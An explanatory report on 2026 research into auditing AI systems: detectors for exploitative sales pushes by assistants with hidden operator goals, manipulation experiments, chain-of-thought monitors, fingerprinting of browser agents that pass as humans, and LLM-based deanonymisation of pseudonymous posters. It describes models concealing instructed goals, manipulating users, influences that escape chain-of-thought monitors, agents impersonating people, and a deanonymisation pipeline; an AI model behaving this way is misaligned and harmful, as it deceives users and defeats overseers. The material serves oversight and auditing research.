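Jiang and colleagues trained two small language models as detectors. They used only replies that open-source models wrote when the system prompt plainly stated the goal, because any auditor could generate such examples. They tested the detectors on new scenarios, on the other versions of the system prompt, and on six closed models from OpenAI and Google.

Some results are AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) values. A detector gives each reply a score, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen reply of the kind the auditor is looking for scores higher than a randomly chosen reply of the other kind. Guessing yields 50 percent, and a perfect detector reaches 100 percent. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the cut-off the auditor chooses for flagging a reply.

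| What the detector had to tell apart | Result |
|---|---|
| Exploitative pushes from all other replies | 94 to 97% AUROC |
| Exploitative pushes from other pushes | 79% accuracy from the reply alone, 83% with the customer's message |
| Pushes under an operator's goal from pushes without one (closed models) | 94% AUROC if the prompt states the goal, 53% if it also orders the model to hide it, 84% for hidden goals after more varied training |

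Exploitation is hard to tell from ordinary salesmanship because both kinds of reply push the same option. Language models without special training did poorly on a test where guessing gets 50 percent. The best averaged 62 percent accuracy on replies with a plainly stated goal, and smaller models scored 52 or 53 percent. An auditor should therefore not rely on a general-purpose assistant to judge from a chat whether the seller took advantage of the customer.

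The detectors did better when they were also given the customer's message, since the same sentence may exploit one customer and not another. The researchers tested this by replacing what the customer had disclosed with its opposite and leaving the reply unchanged. The swap changed the correct label in 4,226 cases. On these, a detector given only the reply could do no better than chance, while one given both the message and the reply got 96 percent right.

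Detection was weakest for vulnerable customers. On open-source models, the better detector missed 15 to 29 percent of exploitative pushes aimed at them, compared with 8 to 16 percent for the controls. Jiang and colleagues suggest that kind replies to a customer who is anxious or short of money also mention the customer's situation, so a comforting sentence and an exploitative one share most of their words.

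The detectors generalized well to unfamiliar models but poorly to unfamiliar vulnerabilities. When given the customer's message, they were about 85 percent accurate on the closed models, which had supplied none of the training data. But when the researchers trained a detector on three of the four vulnerabilities and tested it on the fourth, AUROC was 73 percent, compared with 84 percent for a detector trained on the same amount of data covering all four. Real customers may also mention a bereavement, an illness or a visa about to expire, so an auditor will keep encountering disclosures that were not in the detector's training data.

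### When exploitation is rare, most flags are wrong

In most of these tests, half the replies were of the kind the detector was meant to flag. The share is probably much lower in real traffic, which would make any given flag more likely to be a false alarm.

Suppose a detector flags 79 percent of exploitative replies (its sensitivity) and passes 79 percent of innocent ones (its specificity). These equal rates are an assumption, because the published 79 percent is an overall accuracy, and it comes from a test on pushes only. Suppose also that 1 percent of replies are exploitative. Among 10,000 replies, the detector would flag 79 of the 100 exploitative ones and 2,079 (21 percent) of the 9,900 innocent ones. Of the 2,158 flags, 79 would be correct, which is under 4 percent.

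A detector that screens all replies with a stricter cut-off does better. Jiang and colleagues tested one on a mix in which 9.1 percent of replies were exploitative pushes. It found 67 percent of them, and 65 percent of its flags were correct, so it flagged about 3.6 percent of innocent replies. If it kept the same error rates on traffic with 1 percent exploitation, only about 16 percent of its flags would be correct. Flags that accurate are good enough for choosing which chats a person should read, but not for accusing a shop.

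An auditor with many conversations from the same assistant can measure how often a detector flags its replies. The 79 percent detector would flag 21 percent of replies from an assistant that never exploits anyone, and about 38 percent from one that exploits someone in three replies out of ten. A few hundred conversations would normally be enough to tell these two apart. But the auditor has to know the detector's false-positive rate (the share of innocent cases it flags) for that kind of business, because honest replies from a debt adviser will mention money troubles far more often than honest replies from a bookshop. A hosting platform has enough conversations for this, but a customer has only one, and an agency that reads complaints sees an unrepresentative sample.

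### Whether the operator asked for it

The auditor of a shop's website knows who the operator is, but not whether the operator told the assistant to push an option, because models sometimes do so without being told to. Jiang and colleagues call this question source attribution. It is narrower than tracing an action to an agent and its operator, but a regulator would need to answer it before holding the shop responsible for a deliberate policy.

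When the system prompt stated the goal without asking the model to hide it, the detectors performed well. When the prompt told the model to hide the goal, AUROC fell to 61 percent on the open-source models and 53 percent on the closed ones, which is close to guessing. Two human annotators did little better, judging 56 and 66 percent of 50 such pushes correctly. Exploitation remained as easy to detect as before, at 89 to 90 percent AUROC. An auditor may therefore be able to show that an assistant took advantage of a customer's money troubles, but not that anyone ordered it to.

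Training the detectors on all four kinds of goal prompt, including the one with the order to hide the goal, raised the figure for hidden goals on closed models from 53 to 84 percent. When the researchers left that one out, the detectors again did little better than chance. Training on two other styles of concealment partly made up for the gap. An auditor's success therefore depends on having examples that resemble what the operator is doing, and the operator may use an unfamiliar style. Jiang and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms could instead require operators to register their commercial goals. The auditor could then look up the goal, provided that operators register honestly.

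A sales goal is easier to detect when it leaves something recognisable in the text. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to locate advertisements that a language model had blended into a chatbot's answers. The larger detectors worked well and mostly continued to work when the researchers changed the advertising style. Lightweight detectors, which an ad blocker could run on a customer's own device, became unreliable under the same changes. Even a good detector would have struggled in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, because the assistant's job was to recommend books and the detector would have had to identify which title had a sponsor.

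The exploitation detectors would not have helped there either, because the shop's customers didn't need to confess a weakness to choose a novel. Jiang and colleagues also tested only single replies in English, to invented customers with two options, and every goal went against the model's own preference. In a longer chat, an assistant could spread its persuasion over many innocuous messages, but the auditor would also have more text to examine.

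### Why counting manipulative passages does not measure their effect

An auditor might ignore the operator's intentions and count manipulative passages, assuming that more of them do more harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested this assumption at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards that favoured one side.

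The model had a hidden goal in every chat. One version of its prompt also instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics, while the other instructed it not to deceive or invent misinformation. For the policy chats, a second language model counted replies that contained any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The participant percentages in this table come from the paper's raw counts.

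| Public policy | Goal and manipulative tactics | Goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | not applicable |
| Opponents who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Others whose view grew stronger | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Gave up part of a bonus as a donation | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The share of replies with a cue more than tripled when the assistant was told to manipulate, but no outcome differed significantly between the two kinds of chat. The two assistants changed about as many people's minds, yet an auditor who counted cues would have rated the one told to manipulate more than three times as bad as the other.

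Telling the model to manipulate did matter on some other topics. In the supplement chats, 55 percent of participants with an opposing preference changed sides when the model was told to manipulate, compared with 41 percent when it had only the goal. Akbulut and colleagues did not count cues in those chats, so they can't say whether the cues made the difference. The number of cues is therefore an unreliable measure of effect, but tactics may still matter.

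Participants moved less toward the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting.

The cue counts are also uncertain, because the judge that produced them was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples but only 57 percent on harder cases. People without special training labeled the harder cases, and in a small check, experts agreed with the judge more than with those labels. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the labels, but nobody has a dependable standard for the harder cases.

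Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by a different method in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice, on topics such as loneliness and investing, and measured their beliefs before and after. In most of the chats the model had a hidden aim, sometimes harmful and sometimes benevolent. The researchers then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation on the conversations, and the results did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models that predicted the belief change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. Correlations of that size are useful for studying many conversations together, but much too weak to determine what happened to one customer.

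This limits what a transcript can prove in law. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Although a transcript is good evidence of how the assistant behaved, it does little to establish that harm. Akbulut and colleagues consider the conduct harmful in itself because it undermines a person's ability to reason, but that alone doesn't meet the Act's threshold.

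### What the vendor can see

The vendor receives the system prompt, so it can see whether the operator set a goal. Vendors also already have tools for analysing conversations on a large scale.

Inside knowledge of this sort can also protect users during a chat. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that warns people when a chatbot is manipulating them. They first tried to derive the warnings from the replies alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs hardly more often than chance. The team abandoned this approach and instead had the manipulative agent choose its tactic and hidden aim before writing each reply, then took the warnings from that plan.

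Smith and colleagues tested the interface on 488 people. Without warnings, participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points toward the agent's aim on a 100-point scale. With warnings, they moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop had much less effect, perhaps because they did not explain what the assistant was doing to the customer. Because no group received vague or mistaken warnings, the experiment does not show whether part of the benefit came simply from learning that the chatbot could be manipulative, or what frequent false alarms would do.

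Agents outside the laboratory do not provide a plan that labels their tactics, so the closest thing the vendor has is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. The vendor can have another model check this text for signs of trouble. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested such a monitor on seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Their study concerns influences on the model, not the model's influence on users.

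Each test began with a task that a model answered consistently. The researchers then added a detail that should not have mattered, such as a remark that an airline had drawn criticism for its labour practices. In the incidental version, the detail appeared without any instruction to use it, usually as a passing remark. In the instructed version, the researchers told the model to act on the detail and to keep it out of its reasoning and its answer. The table shows how often the monitor recognised the detail's influence in the chain of thought, counting only cases where the model's behaviour had changed.

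| Task | Instructed, with an order to conceal | Incidental |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 62% | 16% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients and poems | 68% | 57% |
| Answering hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 19% |
| Choosing a software library for a program | 94% | 93% |

The models often revealed the instruction to conceal, because they wrote about it while working out how to follow it. When an incidental detail influenced them, they had no such instruction to discuss, and they often changed their choice but explained it by price or convenience. In the multiple-choice task, the incidental detail was that the correct answers in the worked examples were all in the same position. Grok 3 Mini regularly mentioned this pattern, while the other six models almost never did.

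The monitor's task was easier than it would be for a vendor's monitor, because the researchers specified exactly which detail to look for. Better monitors of the same type would probably still detect incidental influences less often than instructed ones. Duzan and Stickland ran five versions of the monitor on the everyday choices and counted an influence as detected if any version recognised it. The five versions together detected 27 percent of the incidental influences and 88 percent of the instructed ones.

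Part of the gap arises because the monitor flags instructed cases more readily. When the detail had not changed the model's everyday choice, the monitor still flagged 39 percent of instructed cases, compared with 3 percent of incidental ones. On a score that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, instructed influence remains much easier to detect in the everyday choices and the multiple-choice questions, but the advantage disappears in the rating task.

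Operators can unintentionally make hidden influences harder to detect. Duzan and Stickland added an instruction to focus on practical factors such as price and timing, as a developer might do to keep an assistant on topic. Detection of incidental influences on everyday choices fell from 16 to 5 percent, while the models changed their choices almost as often as before.

Detection improved when the model had to reason its way to the influence. In one variant, the researchers hid the connection between a company and its misconduct in a chain of ownership, which the model had to trace before it could react. The monitor then recognised 51 percent of the influences, up from 12 percent. The baseline is 12 percent rather than the 16 percent for all the details in the everyday choices because only some of those details could be rewritten as chains. Most models had to write out their reasoning once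 a chain reached six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't have to until it reached 15. If stronger models can work out more without writing it down, their chains of thought may reveal less.

For the Claude models, the monitor read only the reasoning summaries that Anthropic provides to customers. Anthropic presumably has the full reasoning, so its own monitor might do better on those models.

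A vendor cannot use these percentages to estimate how many manipulated customers it would catch, because nobody in the study received the advice. A sales goal in a system prompt also resembles the instructed cases, which the monitor caught more often than not, and the vendor can find that goal by reading the prompt. The result is more relevant to bias that nobody asked for. A shopping assistant might favour one product because of a stray remark from the customer or a line in a review it has just read. The customer would then get skewed advice, and the vendor's complete log might contain only sensible remarks about price and delivery.

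## Agents that read websites like human visitors

When an agent only reads a web page, the website's visitor log is usually the only record an outsider can check, whereas an agent that persuades someone leaves a conversation an auditor can read. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Cequence examined 281,627 agent visits across five industries in October 2026, and that in 85 percent of them the agent only read pages or compared products.

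### What a web server records

A server needs an address to send a page to, so it always receives the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. It can log this address with the time and the page requested. The visitor's browser also sends a user-agent string, a line of text with the browser's name and version, but any program can put any name in that line.

Other details are harder to fake. Before an encrypted connection starts, the browser lists the encryption methods it supports in order of preference, and these lists differ between programs. Each request also carries headers, which are short fields containing details such as the visitor's preferred language. The website can also include a script that reports key presses, clicks, scrolling and mouse movement, but it works only if the visitor's software runs it. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues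 (2026) tested three conventional web crawlers that did not run the script, so they left no behavioural record. Researchers call a set of such details a fingerprint if it is distinctive enough to recognise a program or a person.

An agent running on its user's own computer may send requests that differ little from the user's own. Many agents control a browser built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, and send the same user-agent string as millions of people. On a home connection, the requests come from the household's IP address. If the user has logged in, the site also links the requests to the user's account.

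Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, reads websites like a human visitor. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how a US appeals court understood the process. Comet loads a shop's page as any browser would. Its built-in assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. The shop's server exchanges data only with the browser on the customer's computer.

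### Crawlers, fetchers and browsing agents

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, distinguish four kinds of AI visitor.

| Kind | Example | Reason for the visit | Connection to a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | OpenAI's GPTBot | A company is collecting text to train models | None |
| Search crawler | Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot | A company is building an index for AI search | None |
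| On-demand fetcher | Perplexity-User | A user's question calls for this page now | One question |
| Browsing agent | Manus, Claude for Chrome | A user has assigned a task, which may involve clicking, typing or logging in | One task |

A search crawler visits a website before any user asks a question. If a user's later question can be answered from the index, the website gets no new visit and logs nothing. An on-demand fetcher visits in response to a question, but from the AI company's servers, so the logged address points to the company rather than the user. A browsing agent can run in a company's cloud or on the user's machine. When it runs on the user's machine, the log points to the user but may not show that an agent was involved.

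### Identification is voluntary

Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers may read which pages, but nothing enforces it. Kang and colleagues cite several studies that found widespread violations by AI crawlers. Wang and colleagues note that site owners often misconfigure the file, so some of the failures are the owners' fault. Sites can also block crawlers outright, but a study cited by Kang and colleagues found that only about 2 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites do.

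AI companies can also publish their crawlers' names and IP addresses. A website can then check whether a visitor that uses the name GPTBot really comes from OpenAI. A site that checks only the name will admit anyone who copies that name, as the bot-detection company DataDome warned in TechIntelPro's *DataDome Report Finds Most Organizations Flying Blind*. Published addresses don't help identify an agent that runs on its users' home connections.

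Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, is meant to stop impostors from copying a bot's name. The company that runs a bot signs part of each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. An impostor who knows only the name can't produce the signature. But companies decide whether to sign, and which requests. Wang and colleagues list Comet, OpenAI's Atlas browser, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern as browsing agents that do not take part. A signature also normally identifies the company behind the agent rather than the customer who gave it the task.

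Adoption of all these methods seems to be low. According to a 2026 DataDome report cited by Wang and colleagues, 80 percent of agents do not properly identify themselves and 80 percent of websites do not verify them. DataDome sells verification, so it benefits from high figures. Counts of AI traffic can also be unreliable. Akamai (2025), for instance, classified AI bots partly by how they identified themselves, which will tend to miss agents that look like people.

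### Seven agents on a test website

If an agent doesn't identify itself, a website has to recognise it from its fingerprint. Wang and colleagues built a website to test how well this works. They gave every visitor a separate copy of the site at a random address, so they knew which agent or person had produced each record.

The researchers tested Atlas, Comet, Browser Use, Skyvern, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Manus. Each agent made 1,000 visits, split equally among three tasks: booking a flight, putting three cheap keyboards in a shopping cart, and posting a summary of a forum discussion. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 records.

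The team turned each visit into 418 browser features, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, and 50 behavioural features from typing, scrolling and mouse use. It trained a classifier on 80 percent of the visits to identify each visitor as human or as one of the seven agents, then tested it on the rest. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of a classifier's identifications that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

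| Features | F1 on familiar tasks | F1 on a task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.82 | not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Browser features performed worst because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome produced identical fingerprints on the same Mac. The classifier labeled all three as Atlas, the agent most often paired with that fingerprint in its training data.

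The agents' behaviour was far more distinctive. The students waited 120 milliseconds between keystrokes on average, with a lot of variation, whereas the agents that typed waited less than 10. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text, even in the forum task, where the prompt told them to type it. Only Claude for Chrome changed its method when given that instruction, and it typed with less than a millisecond between keys. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows shortcut. With all seven agents, the pointer jumped straight to the place it was about to click instead of moving there continuously.

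The drop on unfamiliar tasks suggests that the classifier had partly learned how each agent fills in a particular form, which is a problem for a company that wants to sell one detector to many websites. The F1 score also counts mistaking one agent for another as an error, so a site that only wants to separate agents from people might get better results than these.

Combining both kinds of features almost eliminated the drop, but the browser features may be less useful outside this experiment. Agents that ran locally used the researchers' own few machines in both training and testing, and their browser fingerprints mostly reflected those machines, while the students used other computers. An agent installed on a student's laptop would share much of that student's browser fingerprint, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people and agents may overlap in practice.

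The classifier also needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance with both kinds of features, and about three minutes with behaviour alone. The agents typically finished a task within three minutes. An agent that opens one article and leaves may never type or click, so it produces very little data for the classifier.

### What Cloudflare caught

Wang and colleagues also tested an existing defence, the two free controls for blocking AI bots offered by Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between many websites and their visitors. The team switched on both controls and sent all seven agents to the test site. The controls stopped only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks.

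Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. If so, the only agent that declared itself was also the only one blocked, which gives companies little reason to declare their agents.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cloudflare. The researchers trained their classifier on these seven agents at this same site, whereas Cloudflare's free controls are mainly for blocking known crawlers. The researchers also did not test Cloudflare's paid products. The result still shows what a small website can expect if it relies on the free controls.

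### A second study with a perfect score

In June 2026, Kang and colleagues reported 100 percent accuracy in a similar experiment. They ran six agents 30 times each through seven pages designed to expose differences in how agents perceive a website, and 30 people visited the same pages. One page had a submit button that did nothing, another had a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, and a quiz had hidden labels that contradicted the visible answers.

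Their classifier was right 86 percent of the time from the timing of requests alone, 77 percent from encryption details and 82 percent from headers. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT identified their browser in every request as HeadlessChrome, a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window and is common in automation. But the three agents' encryption details and headers were so similar that the classifier never correctly identified Gemini from either. Behavioural features distinguished all six agents from one another and from the people without error.

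Part of that success may come from the test site. The human participants had instructions to complete all seven pages, which visitors to an ordinary website don't have to do. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the delayed-response page at the end in all 30 runs. The behavioural features included which pages a visitor had opened, so the classifier could have used the missing page to tell these four agents from people.

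All 30 people also used the same laptop, provided by the researchers. Kang and colleagues therefore removed features that might reveal the device or network, and the combined score stayed perfect. The laptop probably doesn't explain the result, but a test of 30 people on one laptop is still weak evidence about visitors with phones, old computers or screen readers.

Wang and colleagues saw no continuous mouse movement from any agent, but Kang and colleagues recorded the pointer moving between clicks for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Kang's team tested different products, such as Claude's general tool for operating a computer instead of its Chrome extension. Website operators who relied on Wang's study and treated mouse movement as proof of a human visitor could mistake the agents in Kang's study for people.

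### From 30 people to live traffic

A perfect score on a small sample is compatible with a fairly high error rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 9 percent of human visitors would have about a 6 percent chance of making no mistakes on 30 of them. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, Kang and colleagues' result rules out only false-positive rates above roughly 10 percent. Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on about 109 human visits, which lowers that limit to just under 3 percent. This calculation assumes the visits were independent, but each student made several. On a site with 100,000 human visits a day, a 3 percent rate would mean 3,000 false alarms a day. As with hidden sales goals, the false alarms could outnumber the correct flags if agents are rare.

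Real visitors also vary in ways that neither experiment covered. For example, a person whose password manager fills in a form produces no keystrokes there, much like an agent. Both classifiers had a fixed list of answers, so they would classify an unlisted agent as one of the listed agents or as a human. Neither team trained a classifier on one version of an agent and tested it on later ones, though both expect fingerprints to change as developers update their products. Agents may also come to behave more like people, with or without any intention to deceive.

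The experiments show that the agents of early and mid-2026 differed from people in ways a website can measure, but not how often a detector would be right about an unknown visitor to a real shop.

### Impersonation in both directions

Cequence's figures come from live traffic, but the company sells detection. Pogorelec describes two cases from autumn 2026 in which visitors pretended to be something else.

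In one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. Attackers were using the agent's name while trying stolen passwords in bulk. There were about one and a half times as many of these fake visits as genuine agent visits in all five industries Cequence was monitoring.

In the other case, a real agent looked like a person. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a telecom company began receiving a new stream of automated traffic. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in to customers' accounts, passed the extra security check, read bills and put devices in shopping carts. Its requests to the company's servers looked like they came from a customer using a normal browser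 on a computer.

The traffic stood out when a new version of the browser was released. The telecom company's human customers took about two weeks to switch, but the new version's share of this traffic went from almost none to about 98 percent in 48 hours. That suggested a single organisation was updating a fleet of browsers in the cloud. No single visit would have shown this, because each one came from a plausible browser with a valid login. Detecting agents this way depends on central updates, so it would work less well for agents that run in their users' own browsers. The traffic seemed automated but harmless, so the company let it continue and kept watching it.

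Web Bot Auth could have exposed the password thieves if the real agent had signed its requests and the marketplace had checked the signatures. It would not have exposed the personal agent, because a missing signature doesn't distinguish an agent from a person using an ordinary browser.

### Perplexity's disputes with Cloudflare and Amazon

Perplexity has been accused of disguising both its crawling and its browsing. According to Kang and colleagues, Cloudflare said it had observed the company getting around robots.txt by sending the user-agent strings of ordinary browsers.

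In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and posed as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising and upselling, according to Mondaq. In an April 2026 appeal brief, Perplexity made the agent's similarity to a human user part of its defence, arguing that an agent sent to shop at Amazon acts no differently from a person with a web browser (Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026)).

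In March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of password-protected parts of the store. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted by McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The customer is therefore the person who accesses Amazon's computers. Perplexity did not access them merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

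The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now be able to sue. The ruling and the server log both lead to the customer, but neither shows much about how far the customer controlled what the assistant did.

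On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Amazon's amended complaint, filed in late September, relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says evidence from servers contradicts what Perplexity told the judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026)).

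The appeals court relied on a supporting brief's statement that Perplexity's servers never access Amazon's directly. When Wang and colleagues ran Comet on their test site, Cloudflare blocked some requests from Perplexity's own servers. Wang and colleagues considered these requests unrelated to the task. The requests don't show that the same thing happened at Amazon, but they do show that an agent in a local browser can leave a second trail that leads to the company behind it.

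In the same week, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Amazon said that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant cannot see passwords. People who sent Muse to Amazon began seeing a notice about an "unauthorized AI agent", so Amazon could evidently recognise at least some of Muse's visits without Muse identifying itself.

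### Who sent the agent, and what it did with the page

If a website's detector correctly identifies a visitor as Skyvern, the site's owner still doesn't know who is running the agent, because anyone can download Skyvern. If the agent runs in a company's cloud, the site's owner could ask the company which customer sent it, but the company might not have kept the record or be willing to share it. If the agent runs on a home computer, the site's owner has the household's IP address and perhaps a customer account.

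The purpose of a visit is even harder to determine. HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) notes that an agent which moves quickly through products and checks out may be a customer's shopping assistant or a fraud bot, because both behave the same way. Fraud later produces a disputed payment, but an agent that only reads leaves no further trace on the website, whatever it does with the information.

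The log may not show which part of a page the agent read. Kang and colleagues explain that some agents read a page's underlying code, so they can take in text further down without scrolling to it. Comet's screenshots go to Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity is better placed than the website to know what the assistant saw. If an agent opened an old forum thread, the forum's log could look the same whether the agent was summarising the discussion or working out who had written the anonymous posts.

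## Identifying anonymous people from public posts

Many people post online under a pseudonym. Deanonymisation means working out who such a person is. An agent can do this from public posts, without contacting the author or accessing their account. Authors can't see the website's visitor log, so they see no sign of it.

### From guessing traits to finding names

Researchers identified people from anonymous data long before language models existed. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used public profiles on the film site IMDb to identify people in a set of film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Their method needed tidy tables of titles, scores and dates. To identify someone from ordinary posts, an investigator had to read everything and follow up the clues by hand. Most people were safe because identifying them wasn't worth that much time.

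In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues showed that language models could do part of this work. They labelled 520 Reddit profiles by hand with traits such as age, location and income, then had nine models infer the traits from the comments. The best model's first guess matched the label about 85 percent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. In one example, GPT-4 placed a commuter in Melbourne because they mentioned waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), Du and colleagues then built agents that collect a user's activity and write the profile without help. A handful of traits together may fit only one person, even if the profile doesn't include a name.

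### The February 2026 study

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used people's traits to identify them. They treated this as a matching task, in which the software is given one profile and must find another by the same person in a large pool, or abstain if its confidence is too low.

The software first uses a language model to read the posts and summarize the details that might identify the author, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby. It then turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and shortlists the candidates whose numbers are closest. Finally, language models compare the shortlisted profiles with the original in detail, pick one or none, and rate how likely the match is. The researchers can set a minimum rating below which the software names nobody.

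To score the software, the researchers had to know the right answers, which nobody has for people who are really anonymous. They therefore constructed pairs of profiles from accounts whose owners they could match with certainty:

- They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts.
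- They split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users by community, with posts in the main film forum on one side and posts in five smaller film forums on the other.
- They split 5,000 Reddit users' comments by date, leaving a gap of a year between the halves, and added the later halves of 5,000 other users as decoys.

The results combine two measures. Precision is the share of the software's answers that are right, and recall is the share of findable people that it correctly finds. Suppose 100 accounts each have a match in the pool, and the software names someone for 60 of them and gets 54 right. Its precision is 54 out of 60, or 90 percent, and its recall is 54 out of 100, or 54 percent. A stricter cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall, because the software also gives no answer for some people it would have identified correctly.

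The table shows recall when the cut-off is strict enough for 99 percent precision. The older method is an adaptation of the Netflix attack.

| Test | Candidates in the pool | Recall, older method | Recall, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit, split by film forum | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit, split by date | 10,000 | close to 0% | about a third |

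At 90 percent precision, recall was 54.2 percent in the first test and 8.5 percent in the second. Recall was lower in the second test because the software saw only film opinions, and almost half of the users had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts. Among users who had mentioned ten or more films in both sets, recall at the same precision was 48.1 percent.

The detailed comparison at the end made the biggest difference. On Hacker News, the embedding search alone reached only 4.4 percent recall at 99 percent precision. The 45.1 percent figure is somewhat sensitive to small changes. At that precision the software can make only four or five mistakes, so one or two more would move the cut-off, and the paper's separate test of pool sizes gives 33 percent for a pool of the same size.

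The older method scored near zero mostly because it can't handle free text. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reran the Netflix attack on the kind of data it was designed for, using real rating tables and pools of 1,000 users. When the attacker knew eight of a person's ratings, the older method identified about 98 percent of people and OpenAI's GPT-5 identified 99 percent. With only two ratings, GPT-5 identified 79 percent and the older method 56 to 60 percent, while Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the older method.

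Lermen and colleagues also tested an agent with web search but no pool of candidates. Given summaries, stripped of identifying details, of 338 Hacker News accounts, it named 226 owners correctly and 25 wrongly, for one to four dollars per account.

### Do the results apply to people who are hiding?

The people in these tests weren't hiding their identities. The Hacker News users had linked their own LinkedIn pages, and a reader of *Large scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong, objected that such users are less careful about what they share. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall probably overstates the share of real targets an attacker could identify. But they argue that the rate of false matches should still apply, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average profile.

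Even if that is true, precision doesn't carry over. Most pseudonymous authors may have no matching profile in the attacker's pool, and any name the software gives for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues estimated that a version of their attack would still have about 9 percent recall at 90 percent precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. They based this on about 5,000 accounts without a match, and the figure is possible only if the software named nobody for any of them. But zero mistakes in 5,000 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, if 100 of a million accounts had a match, the software could name 9 people correctly and some 600 wrongly. The people named wrongly would be no more likely to notice than those named correctly.

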